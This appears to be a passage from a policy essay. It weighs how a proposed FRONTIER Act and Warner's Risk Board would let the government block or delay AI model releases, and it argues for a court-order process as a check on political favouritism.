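The July FRONTIER Act leaves room for favouritism because it gives the power to block a release to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee who also chooses the under secretary for AI security. The Secretary must consult the under secretary but may ignore the advice. Warner's Risk Board is a better model for writing the tests, because its members would come from several agencies and from outside government, serve fixed terms and disclose their financial interests. The board would have no power to block a release.

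The FRONTIER Act contains one strong protection against informal pressure. Its section on emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. But an official could avoid this restriction by giving a different reason, such as foreign policy. A stronger version would cover every federal action meant to delay or prevent a release, whatever the stated reason.

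Supporters of approval power reply that a wrongly blocked model can come out later, while nobody can recall dangerous weights once people have copied them. ARI itself wants the government to be able to prohibit or pause deployment in the most serious cases, under a "fair and clearly defined procedure". The reply is persuasive for open-weight models that could contribute to mass deaths. It is weaker for hosted models, which the developer can switch off, although doing so cannot undo a past attack. Supporters also understate the harm of a wrongful refusal. A model blocked until after an election may eventually come out, but too late for voters to use it before they vote.

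The danger of irreversible harm can justify blocking a release, but a judge can do that as well as the Secretary can. Congress could therefore let the government hold an open-weight release for a few days while it seeks a court order. Hosted models would face no waiting period, and the government would have to sue to restrict them. A biased official could still cause a short delay, and a court could still make a disastrous mistake. But an official could not keep a rival's or critic's model off the market for months without proving anything to a judge.
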